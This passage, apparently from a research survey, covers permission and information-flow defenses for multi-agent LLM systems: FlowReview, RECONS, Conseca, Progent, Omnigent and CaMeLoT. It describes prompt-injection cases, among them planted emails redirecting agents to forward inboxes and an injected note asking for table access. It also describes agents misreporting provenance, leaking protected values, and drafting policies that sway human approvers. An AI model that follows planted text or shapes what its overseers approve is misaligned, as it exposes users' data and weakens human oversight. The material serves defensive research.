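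Agents can also correctly record where information came from but misreport what it permits. In another experiment, groups of up to 16 agents passed along an outsider's claim about whether an action was allowed. The agents recorded the chain of handoffs correctly in 202 of 840 runs when the researchers specified only the type of each provenance field, and in 834 of 840 when the researchers explained exactly what each field meant. Even with the explanations, at least one agent misreported what the outsider had claimed or how far to trust it in 676 of the 840 runs.

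*MasDrift* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent receives its task but not the limits the user placed on it. FlowReview does not rely on agents to pass on such limits or to report where messages came from. Ordinary software records which message came from which, and the gate checks the company's policy directly.

### Material written by the agents themselves

FlowReview did less well when models wrote the messages. Zhang and colleagues gave each of three agents one piece of a governed object and had them write a message, a stored note and a handoff, and a fourth agent had to put the pieces together. The researchers ran 60 pairs of tasks, using five different models as the fourth agent.

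With separate review, only 3 of the 60 prohibited uses went ahead, all with Gemma 3, and joint review stopped those three. But the agents completed only 15 of the 60 authorized uses (C = 25%) and 27 of the 60 surrounding tasks. The low number of leaks is therefore weak evidence of safety, since agents can't leak a value they can't assemble.

In one of these tasks, the three pieces were SYNTH_C, ODE_REV and IEW_001. Planted text told the fourth agent to join them and send the result even if policy forbade it. Gemma tried to do so under both policies, and the gate with joint review blocked the prohibited message and sent the authorized one. The task still failed in both runs because Gemma had also copied into its report an instruction about sending the value.

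The researchers then had ordinary software join the pieces. Working from the same checked pieces, a model completed 14 of 40 authorized uses and the software completed all 40. The software needed a registered description of the finished object, so this approach suits records with a known format better than conclusions that an agent draws from several documents.

The gate stopped every harmful action in two tests on AgentDojo tasks, but its effect on task success was mixed. In 24 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one agent passed along a harmful action with the real task, and the last agent had instructions to attempt both. The harmful action went ahead 21 times without the gate and never with it. Successful tasks rose from 9 to 21, because the benchmark fails a run that makes unwanted changes, such as forwarding a private email. In 32 tasks with Qwen3-32B and the benchmark's own attacks, the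 gate reduced harmful actions from 20 to none, but successful tasks fell from 15 to 6.

### Who receives a value

A value can also reach the wrong agent whole. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) describes a user who gives private information to an agent that is allowed to have it. To get the work done, that agent passes the information to a second agent that isn't allowed to have it. Nobody has attacked the system, and the information is equally sensitive in both messages, so a filter that checks only for sensitivity must either remove it from both or leave it in both.

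To find out how the arrangement of agents affects this, Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 scenarios from corporate, financial, medical and legal work. They started with two agents, then added others that had no permission to see the protected value. The table shows how often the value reached at least one added agent. The ranges cover ordinary use and two kinds of attack.

| Arrangement | Scenarios in which a newcomer received the value |
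|---|---|
| Two original agents | 0% |
| Seven agents, one of them coordinating the rest | 34.4–38.6% |
| Four, seven or ten agents that all talk to each other | 43.1–47.8% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9–52.2% |

The zero is true by definition, because an arrangement with only the two original agents has no added agents to receive a value. The share of scenarios with any unauthorized disclosure hardly changed, staying between 60.6% and 62.8% in every arrangement. Adding agents mostly changed who received a value, not whether it was disclosed without authorization. A company that adds an agent to a workflow should therefore check permissions again, even if the task and the data stay the same.

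The software connecting the agents also affected how often newcomers received the value. In the hierarchy, they received it in 49.9% of ordinary runs with LangGraph, a toolkit that keeps a shared state for the agents, and 24.7% with AutoGen, which passes messages between them. When the value had to go through an intermediate agent in AutoGen, it reached a newcomer in only 2.8% of runs, perhaps because agents often left it out when they wrote the next message. LangGraph showed no such drop. The rate also varied with the model, from 9.3% to 65.8% across four models in the larger arrangements, so knowing how the agents are connected isn't enough to predict it.

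### Changing a message for its recipient

RECONS, the system that Ogundoyin and Ikram propose, changes messages that Fides would block because the recipient is not allowed to read them. It detects protected values, checks which ones the recipient is allowed to have, and alters the rest. It can replace an account number with an encrypted one in the same format, replace a name with a pseudonym, or rewrite a sentence about a diagnosis. If none of these works, it deletes the value.

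The researchers compared RECONS with two systems that ignore the recipient, on 405 scenarios not used during development. They also tested a version of RECONS that used a list of permitted fields without checking who would receive them.

| System | Prohibited disclosures remaining | Authorized disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which removes fixed types of data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Removing every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
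| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS without the recipient check | 29.81% | 100% |

RECONS left almost as few prohibited disclosures as removing everything did, and kept far more of the authorized ones. However, the figures for authorized disclosures come from only 303 instances, and just 10 of the 405 scenarios contained any information that an agent was allowed to share. (The paper also reports that agents with no protection kept 0% of authorized disclosures, which doesn't fit its own definition, since an unaltered message still contains the value.)

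The last row of the table suggests that the recipient check contributed little to the advantage over removing everything. A simple list of permitted fields, without that check, kept even more authorized disclosures. Adding the check prevented roughly 190 further prohibited disclosures out of 34,581, but also blocked about 18 authorized ones. The check might matter more in a company where many fields are open to some agents and closed to others.

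In 95.5% of the remaining disclosures, RECONS never detected the value, so it never checked whether the disclosure was permitted. It did worst on information that is sensitive because of its meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, and left 55.7% of those prohibited disclosures in place. It also often can't identify the recipient, because the logs record one for messages between agents and reads from shared memory, but not for tool calls or stored files.

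Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for the kind of leak that FlowReview addresses. They examined 172,949 pairs of agents to see whether combining the information two agents held would reveal a protected value that neither had, and confirmed no cases. In these scenarios, values escaped because agents forwarded them whole. Zhang and colleagues divided the values among the agents beforehand, but nobody did so here, so the result doesn't rule out such leaks in other workflows.

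### Disclosures that no single run reveals

Joint review covers the material from one run, but some violations appear only when several runs are compared. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the assistant offers different meeting times depending on whether a busy period is a confidential job interview or an ordinary meeting. Every offer lists times when the user is free, so no single offer looks wrong, but the pattern across offers reveals something about the interview.

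Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor must compare runs to detect this without false alarms, as with the clinic that writes only to patients with diabetes. Somebody must also specify which facts the assistant's offers may depend on. In the calendar example, these are the free and busy times. The researchers expect that specifying these facts can take substantial human judgment for realistic work.

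## Conseca and Progent: writing permissions before the task runs

A company can write permissions by hand for a few registered records, as FlowReview requires. But an assistant that answers email and organizes files would need different rules for each request, too many to write by hand. Conseca and Progent, two systems from 2025, have a language model write the rules and ordinary code enforce them.

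### A policy for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian presented Conseca in *Contextual Agent Security*, a paper at an operating systems workshop in May 2025. Conseca gives a language model the user's request, the documentation for the agent's tools and "trusted context", which is information the developer believes attackers can't tamper with. The model writes a policy for that one task. It never sees the contents of emails or files, so an instruction planted in one of them can't change the policy. A gate then checks each action the agent proposes. If the policy forbids the action, the gate gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else.

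In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work email and reply to anything urgent. The trusted context includes her username and a list of users' addresses. The policy looks like this:

| Tool | Allowed? | Conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Yes | Sender contains "alice", recipient contains "@work.com", subject contains "urgent" | The task needs urgent replies from Alice to users on the work email list |
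| `delete_email` | No | None | The task doesn't involve deleting email |

The reasons let a person check the conditions against them. Here, the reason limits recipients to a list of users, but the condition accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including one at "work.com.example.org". The condition on the subject is weak too, because the agent writes the subject line and can put "urgent" in any message.

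Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 tasks of their own, using Gemini 1.5 Pro on a Linux machine with invented users and files. These are averages over five runs:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column is based largely on one planted email, which told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email into categories. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian call these results preliminary.

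They also describe two limits they consider fundamental. The policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what is normal in the user's workplace. Hiding untrusted text from the model also hides information it may need. If the user writes "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the model has to decide what to permit without knowing what the manager asked for. The developer can trust more context to get a more precise policy, but this gives attackers more ways to influence it. The prototype trusts file names, for instance, so anyone who can name a file on the machine can add a few words to what the model reads when it writes the policy.

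### Permissions that need approval to grow

Progent handles the manager's email by letting the policy change as the agent works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a list of rules, each naming a tool and setting conditions on its arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's own Slack account. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and can propose a new one after every tool result:

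| What the agent has just learned | Calls the policy allows | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | `search_emails(sender = alice@gmail.com, subject = "TODOs for the week")` | |
| The to-do list | The same, plus `read_emails(recent = 20)`, `get_slack_info()` and `send_slack_msg` to anyone | Wider, so it needs approval |
| The user's Slack name, "alice" | The same, but `send_slack_msg` only to alice | Narrower, so it takes effect at once |
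| Twenty emails, one with a planted request to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com | No change | Adding `send_email` would need approval |

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, to tell wider from narrower. If P is the set of calls that the current policy allows and P′ the set that the new one would allow, the change can take effect automatically only if

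P′ ⊆ P

so a change that removes one permission and adds another doesn't qualify. An attacker who fools the model can make it propose anything, but the proposal can't widen the agent's permissions without approval. A company can send requests for wider permissions to a person, refuse them all or approve them all, though approving them all gives up the protection.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. On AgentDojo, 6% of policy updates needed approval. At that rate, the agent would interrupt someone about three times during a job with 50 updates.

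An outside review, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), raises three objections to *Progent* (first released in April 2025). First, people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Second, text planted in a tool's result could lead the model that updates the policy to loosen it. Third, Progent checks only tool calls, so an attacker can still make the agent give its user a false answer. The solver's check addresses the second objection, provided that whoever approves the change isn't fooled as well.

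Both systems check the arguments of a call, but neither tracks where the arguments came from. The payments agent could therefore pay the false account unless a rule restricted payments to the one on file. The source matters mainly when someone writes or approves the policy.

### A declared purpose

Databricks, a data software company, sells the same general idea under the name intent-based authorization. In *Permission isn't purpose*, Sinha and Zaharia describe how it works in Omnigent, the company's open-source agent software. This is the vendor's own account, and it reports one demonstration with no measured results.

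In the demonstration, a user asks an agent to check the quality of a table of customer records and post a summary to a dashboard. The agent can also give people access to tables, which it needs to do for other jobs. Someone has typed a note into one of the records, claiming that an audit is under way and asking the agent to give an outside address access to the table. Without a declared purpose, the agent grants the access and logs it as routine audit work. With the purpose "run the quality check and post a summary", the policy allows the agent to read the table, requires a person's approval for the dashboard post, and denies the request for access.

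The agent can draft the policy from a plain description, but a person has to approve it. After that, the agent has no tool for removing it. The agent can add another policy if a person agrees, but a single denial overrides any number of permissions, so the new policy can't permit anything the old one denies.

Omnigent reduces purpose to a decision about each tool, whereas Tschantz and colleagues defined it by the plan a person was following. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that the policy controls which actions run but not what data passes through them. The agent could still copy customers' details into the summary, and only the person approving the post might notice.

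The three systems leave room for different mistakes:

| System | What the model that writes the policy sees | Who can widen the policy during the task | How the policy can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The request and trusted context | Nobody, though the agent can ask the user to confirm an action | The model misjudges what the user wants, or can't foresee what the task needs |
| Progent | The request and tool results | Whoever approves expansions | Planted text shapes a proposal, and the approver accepts it |
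| Omnigent | A person's description | A person | The description is too broad, or the person approves a careless draft |

### Alice, Bob and decision roles

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses an example to explain what an approver has to judge. A user tells an assistant to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a partner's contact. The company's directory identifies the contact as Alice. A document that the assistant retrieves for the report contains an instruction to copy in Bob.

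The directory and the document both contain text about who should receive the report, but the assistant may act only on the directory. The user's grant already covers the partner's contact, and the directory supplies the name. The document contains a request to send the report to someone the grant doesn't cover. Zhou and Zhang use the term "decision role" for the decisions that a source may influence. For example, a retrieved document may supply facts for the report, a directory may identify a recipient, and a designated approver may authorize a release.

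A label of "trusted" or "untrusted" can't express this. The directory is trustworthy, but if somebody added an instruction to it to copy in Bob, that instruction would still have no authority to widen the grant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a record of who gave authority to whom and a record of where information came from and where it can go. A gate needs the first to determine what authority exists, and the second to determine whether the text behind a proposed action is entitled to use it.

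Decision roles also show why limiting the form of an answer is not enough. Suppose the assistant asks another agent "is this draft approved for external release?" and accepts only yes or no. As with Fides's yes-or-no answers, a single bit can do a lot of damage, because a wrong yes would release the whole draft. An agent that checks spelling might honestly answer yes because it has finished its own review. The gate therefore has to check whether the source of the answer has the authority to approve a release.

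A source's role can disappear when an agent summarizes. "The director approved sending this to Alice" may become "the report has been approved", which seems to allow sending it to Bob too. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to the original statement and to the decisions its source may influence. They acknowledge that these links are hard to maintain when an agent combines or rewrites claims from several sources.

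### Granting access in stages

An agent often can't tell what access it needs until it has done some searching. Zhou and Zhang propose granting access in stages. The user first allows a limited search, the agent uses what it finds to plan the work, and the user then decides separately whether to grant more access.

They would also have the agent look for a plan that fits the permissions it already has. Let Π be the set of plans that would do the job well enough, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions already granted. The agent looks for

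a plan π in Π such that A(π) ⊆ G

and asks for more only if it can't find one. For example, the assistant could write the report on the company's own computers, or it could send a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. If it considers only the outside service, even the smallest set of permissions for that plan will expose more data than the job requires.

Progent's example already works in stages, since the agent starts with permission to search for one email. Staging helps most when searching is much less dangerous than acting. But the agent may have to read untrusted text during the search, and that text can influence the plan it asks the user to approve. Some records are also too sensitive for an exploratory search.

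### Checking a plan before it runs

If an agent writes out its whole plan in advance, software can check the plan before anything happens. CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this with rules in computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about every path a program might take. A rule that the agent must confirm it has the right computer before disconnecting it from the network looks like this:

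A[¬isolate U confirmed]

Here A means "on every path", ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so on every path the agent must not isolate the computer until it has confirmed the computer's identity.

Nikolaou and colleagues rewrote CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo in this form and could fully express 22. The other six depend on facts that don't exist until the program runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to check these policies during the task. In four further tests, requests led the planner to leave out required steps. In one, the user said time was short and told the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT rejected all four plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected none.

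The checker enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. In the security scenario that Nikolaou and colleagues built, the agent may decide that an alert is a false alarm, but one of their seven rules requires every path to disconnect the computer. A plan that sensibly left the computer connected after a false alarm would therefore fail.

CaMeLoT sends a failed plan back for repair until a version passes or it reaches a limit. Girrens and Wang left such a loop out of their system so that a planner can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. CaMeLoT's loop finishes before any tool runs, so text planted in tool results can't reach it. The planner could still produce a plan that satisfies a rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

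CaMeLoT also needs a complete plan at the start, so it has the same failures that fixed plans caused in multi-CaMeL. Progent can work with an agent that decides one step at a time.

### Naming the uses

Rules about use have to name the uses, and the systems above mostly use tool names for this. This is convenient because a gate can check which tool an agent calls. But an agent can call `send_email` to reply to a colleague, disclose a secret or approve an invoice, and a condition on the recipient's address doesn't distinguish these uses.

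Lee and Lee (*Subjects, Not Authors*, 2026) work on software that lets companies exchange trade documents, such as certificates of origin, under machine-readable agreements. The agreements use ODRL, a standard language for permissions and duties concerning data. Lee and Lee wanted to require the removal of certain sensitive fields before a document reached an AI agent, but the standard vocabulary had no term for this duty, and the software did not let them register one.

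They added one term to the vocabulary, which took 18 lines in existing files and two short new files. The term was still in place after an automated negotiation between the provider's and the consumer's software. This suggests that two companies need only a few terms for the exchange at hand, each tied to code that carries it out, rather than a vocabulary for every possible use of data. A third company still can't use the term unless it installs the extension, and somebody has to decide which fields count as sensitive.

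### Reading a document without being swayed by it

Suppose an agent that reviews scientific papers gives one a higher score because the paper claims that leading experts consider it the best work in its field. The paper contains no instruction, and the agent calls no forbidden tool. In the position paper *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the property this agent lacks "judgment integrity". They conclude that neither Progent nor CaMeL provides it, because both control tool calls but not the model's reasoning.

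Let q be the user's request, d the data the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. Judgment integrity requires

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every "task-irrelevant" change δ, where ⊕ here means applying the change to the data. A change is task-irrelevant if it wouldn't alter the answer that a correct reasoner would give.

The definition is hard to apply because it depends on knowing the correct answer. That is easy if the agent only has to add up the lines of an invoice, but harder if the supplier writes that its staff won't get their wages unless the company pays this week. The message is relevant if the company tries to help small suppliers, but not if it pays strictly by due date. The company has to settle its own policy before anyone can say whether the agent was manipulated. The equation also doesn't require good decisions, since an agent that approved every invoice would satisfy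 it.

A company can still test the clear cases by preparing pairs of documents that differ only in something everyone agrees shouldn't matter, then running the agent many times on each, as in the experiments that remove a message to measure its influence. Such tests would reveal a bias towards papers that praise themselves, but they can't cover every possible δ, and an attacker may find a wording that nobody tested.

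### Why safety can be undecidable

If an agent can change the policy that governs it, a check of that policy must also cover what the agent could later permit itself to do. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem for computer systems in general in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands check whether certain rights are present and then change the table. According to lecture notes by Langweg, the changes are built from six basic operations: adding or deleting a right, and creating or deleting a subject or an object. The "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands could give a particular subject a particular right.

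Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every system. Commands can use the table as a computer's memory and carry out any calculation in it, so someone could design a system in which a program gains a right exactly when some calculation finishes. No general method can tell which calculations finish.

The question becomes decidable if each command may perform only one basic operation. As Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited* explains, a command then can't create a subject and give it rights in the same step, so every new subject starts out the same. An algorithm needs to consider adding at most one, which leaves a limited number of cases to check. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected an error in a proof about how hard this restricted problem is.)

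The restriction excludes a lot of ordinary behaviour, since even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations. Sandhu (1992) observed in *The Typed Access Matrix Model* that most policies of practical interest fall into the undecidable cases. Safety can be much easier to decide in particular designs. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* mentions one, also from 1976, in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

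The result doesn't prevent Progent's solver from comparing two policies, since the policies don't change during the comparison. The result applies to systems whose members can keep changing each other's rights, which may include a group of agents that can create new agents and give them permissions.

### Changing a policy and influencing its approver

Lee and Lee avoid the undecidable problem by removing the agent's ability to change rights. In their design, an agent can draft a policy but can't publish it. Publishing requires a credential that a separate service issues after a person approves the draft, and agents have no access to that service. No sequence of an agent's own actions can give it a right that the published policies don't grant. They describe their proof of this as "shallow by design", because it follows directly from removing the operation.

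Lee and Lee also say that preventing the agent from authorizing a policy covers only the smaller half of the security problem, because the agent can still write the text that a person authorizes. An attacker might plant an instruction in a column name that the drafting agent reads, and an honest reviewer might then publish a policy that suits the attacker. They have closed what they call the authorization channel, through which an agent could approve a policy itself, but the influence channel, through which it can affect what a person approves, stays open.

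An experiment tested what could get through the influence channel by making 90 single edits to a trade agreement and comparing the results of 344,512 possible requests before and after each edit. The design was fixed before the edits were generated. Without any review, 75 of the edits changed what the agreement allowed or required.

Six of the edits only moved a field to a less sensitive class without changing the policy's wording, and an automatic check that read only the policy text missed all six. For example, the agreement requires the software to anonymize identities, including that of the consignee, the party receiving the goods. If someone reclassifies the consignee as a public trade fact, the requirement's wording stays the same but it no longer protects the consignee's name. The payments agent's rule, "Pay only the account on file", has the same weakness, because it gives no protection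 if an attacker can get someone to approve a change to the file.

To fix this, Lee and Lee propose treating reclassification as a policy change and sending it to two reviewers. Their check was also unreliable for edits to the policy text. On a narrow reading of its conditions, it missed 33 of the 69 edits that had an effect. On a broader reading, it caught all 69 but also flagged all 15 that had no effect. The researchers constructed the edits, so these figures don't show how often such changes occur in practice. They also didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a harmful edit after the check flagged it.

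### When a policy becomes a credential

A correct policy can still fail if its restrictions are lost when the system turns it into a credential. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, the user permits an assistant to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records both the summary and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail but specifies neither. The mail service checks the credential correctly and lets the assistant send anything to Bob.

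Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives everything those controls would allow, and α translates this into the policy's terms. The result must lie within ⟦P⟧, the set of things the policy permits. In this case it does not, because the controls would allow sending mail to Bob, which the policy does not permit.

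To fix this, either the mail service or a gate in front of it can check the recipient and the content. Lee and Lee tested a gate of this kind by turning an agreement's duty to anonymize fields into a filter on a tool's output. The protected values reached the model in all 105 test cases when they only told the model about the duty, and in none when they used the filter. But the filter worked on named fields, and it missed the protected value in all seven cases where a literal search could find it elsewhere, such as in free text.

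To write such checks, a company has to know what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which describe what data a tool may read, what it may send and to whom, and what it may change. A gate could compare the contract with the policy before each call. If the contract lists effects the tool can't have, the gate will block useful work, and the gate will miss any actual effects the contract leaves out.

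Contracts also go out of date. A tool might start forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and arguments. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing a tool's effects between versions and asking for approval again if a new effect falls outside the grant. This works best when the company can examine the code. If the service runs on someone else's computers, the company can test it with harmless data and watch where the data goes, but the service may behave differently later.

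A developer's own description of a tool may not be enough. Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 add-on skills for agents. They argue that a system must confine each tool to its documented behaviour while the tool runs. An effect contract could specify those limits, though Zhou and Zhang offer this as a research direction and haven't tested it.

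### When approvals tire people

Many of these remedies eventually rely on a person's approval. Lee and Lee assume that approvers are honest but will start approving drafts without reading them properly if too many arrive. An attacker who writes the drafts would then, in effect, be publishing policies.

Lee and Lee propose limiting how many flagged drafts each person may review in a given period and how many each company may submit. These limits keep reviewers from being overloaded, but companies have to wait longer for reviews. Each approval would cover only the exact text the reviewer saw, work only once and expire soon. In a simulation, three reviewers who could each handle 20 drafts per period kept up with 200 companies that each submitted one draft every five periods, but fell behind with 500. Letting each company review its own routine drafts reduces the load on the central reviewers.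 How much it helps depends on how many drafts involve reclassification, which Lee and Lee haven't measured in real use.

Zhou and Zhang would ask users for approval less often. If several tool calls carry out one decision that the user has already approved, the agent could reuse that approval and ask again only when it needs more authority. When it does ask, the agent should also tell the user whether a less intrusive option exists.

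However, reusing approvals can let agents perform an action more times than the user approved. Suppose a user approves the purchase of one item, and the agent gives two other agents permission to buy one item each. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two items. A retry can also cause a duplicate purchase, because a request that seems to have timed out may have gone through.

The standard solution is a shared record in which an agent reserves a purchase before making it. The agent has to check and reserve in a single step so that two agents can't both claim the last item. If the outcome is unclear, the reservation stays in place until someone finds out what happened. Each purchase keeps the same identifier across retries so the seller can recognize a repeated request.

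Zhou and Zhang point out that a language model may not repeat a request in the same form. After a timeout, it might change the arguments, split the request in two or choose another tool, so the identifiers would no longer match. A payments agent that retried through a second bank could pay the 8,200 euros twice on one approval, unless both banks' tools had to draw on the same reservation.
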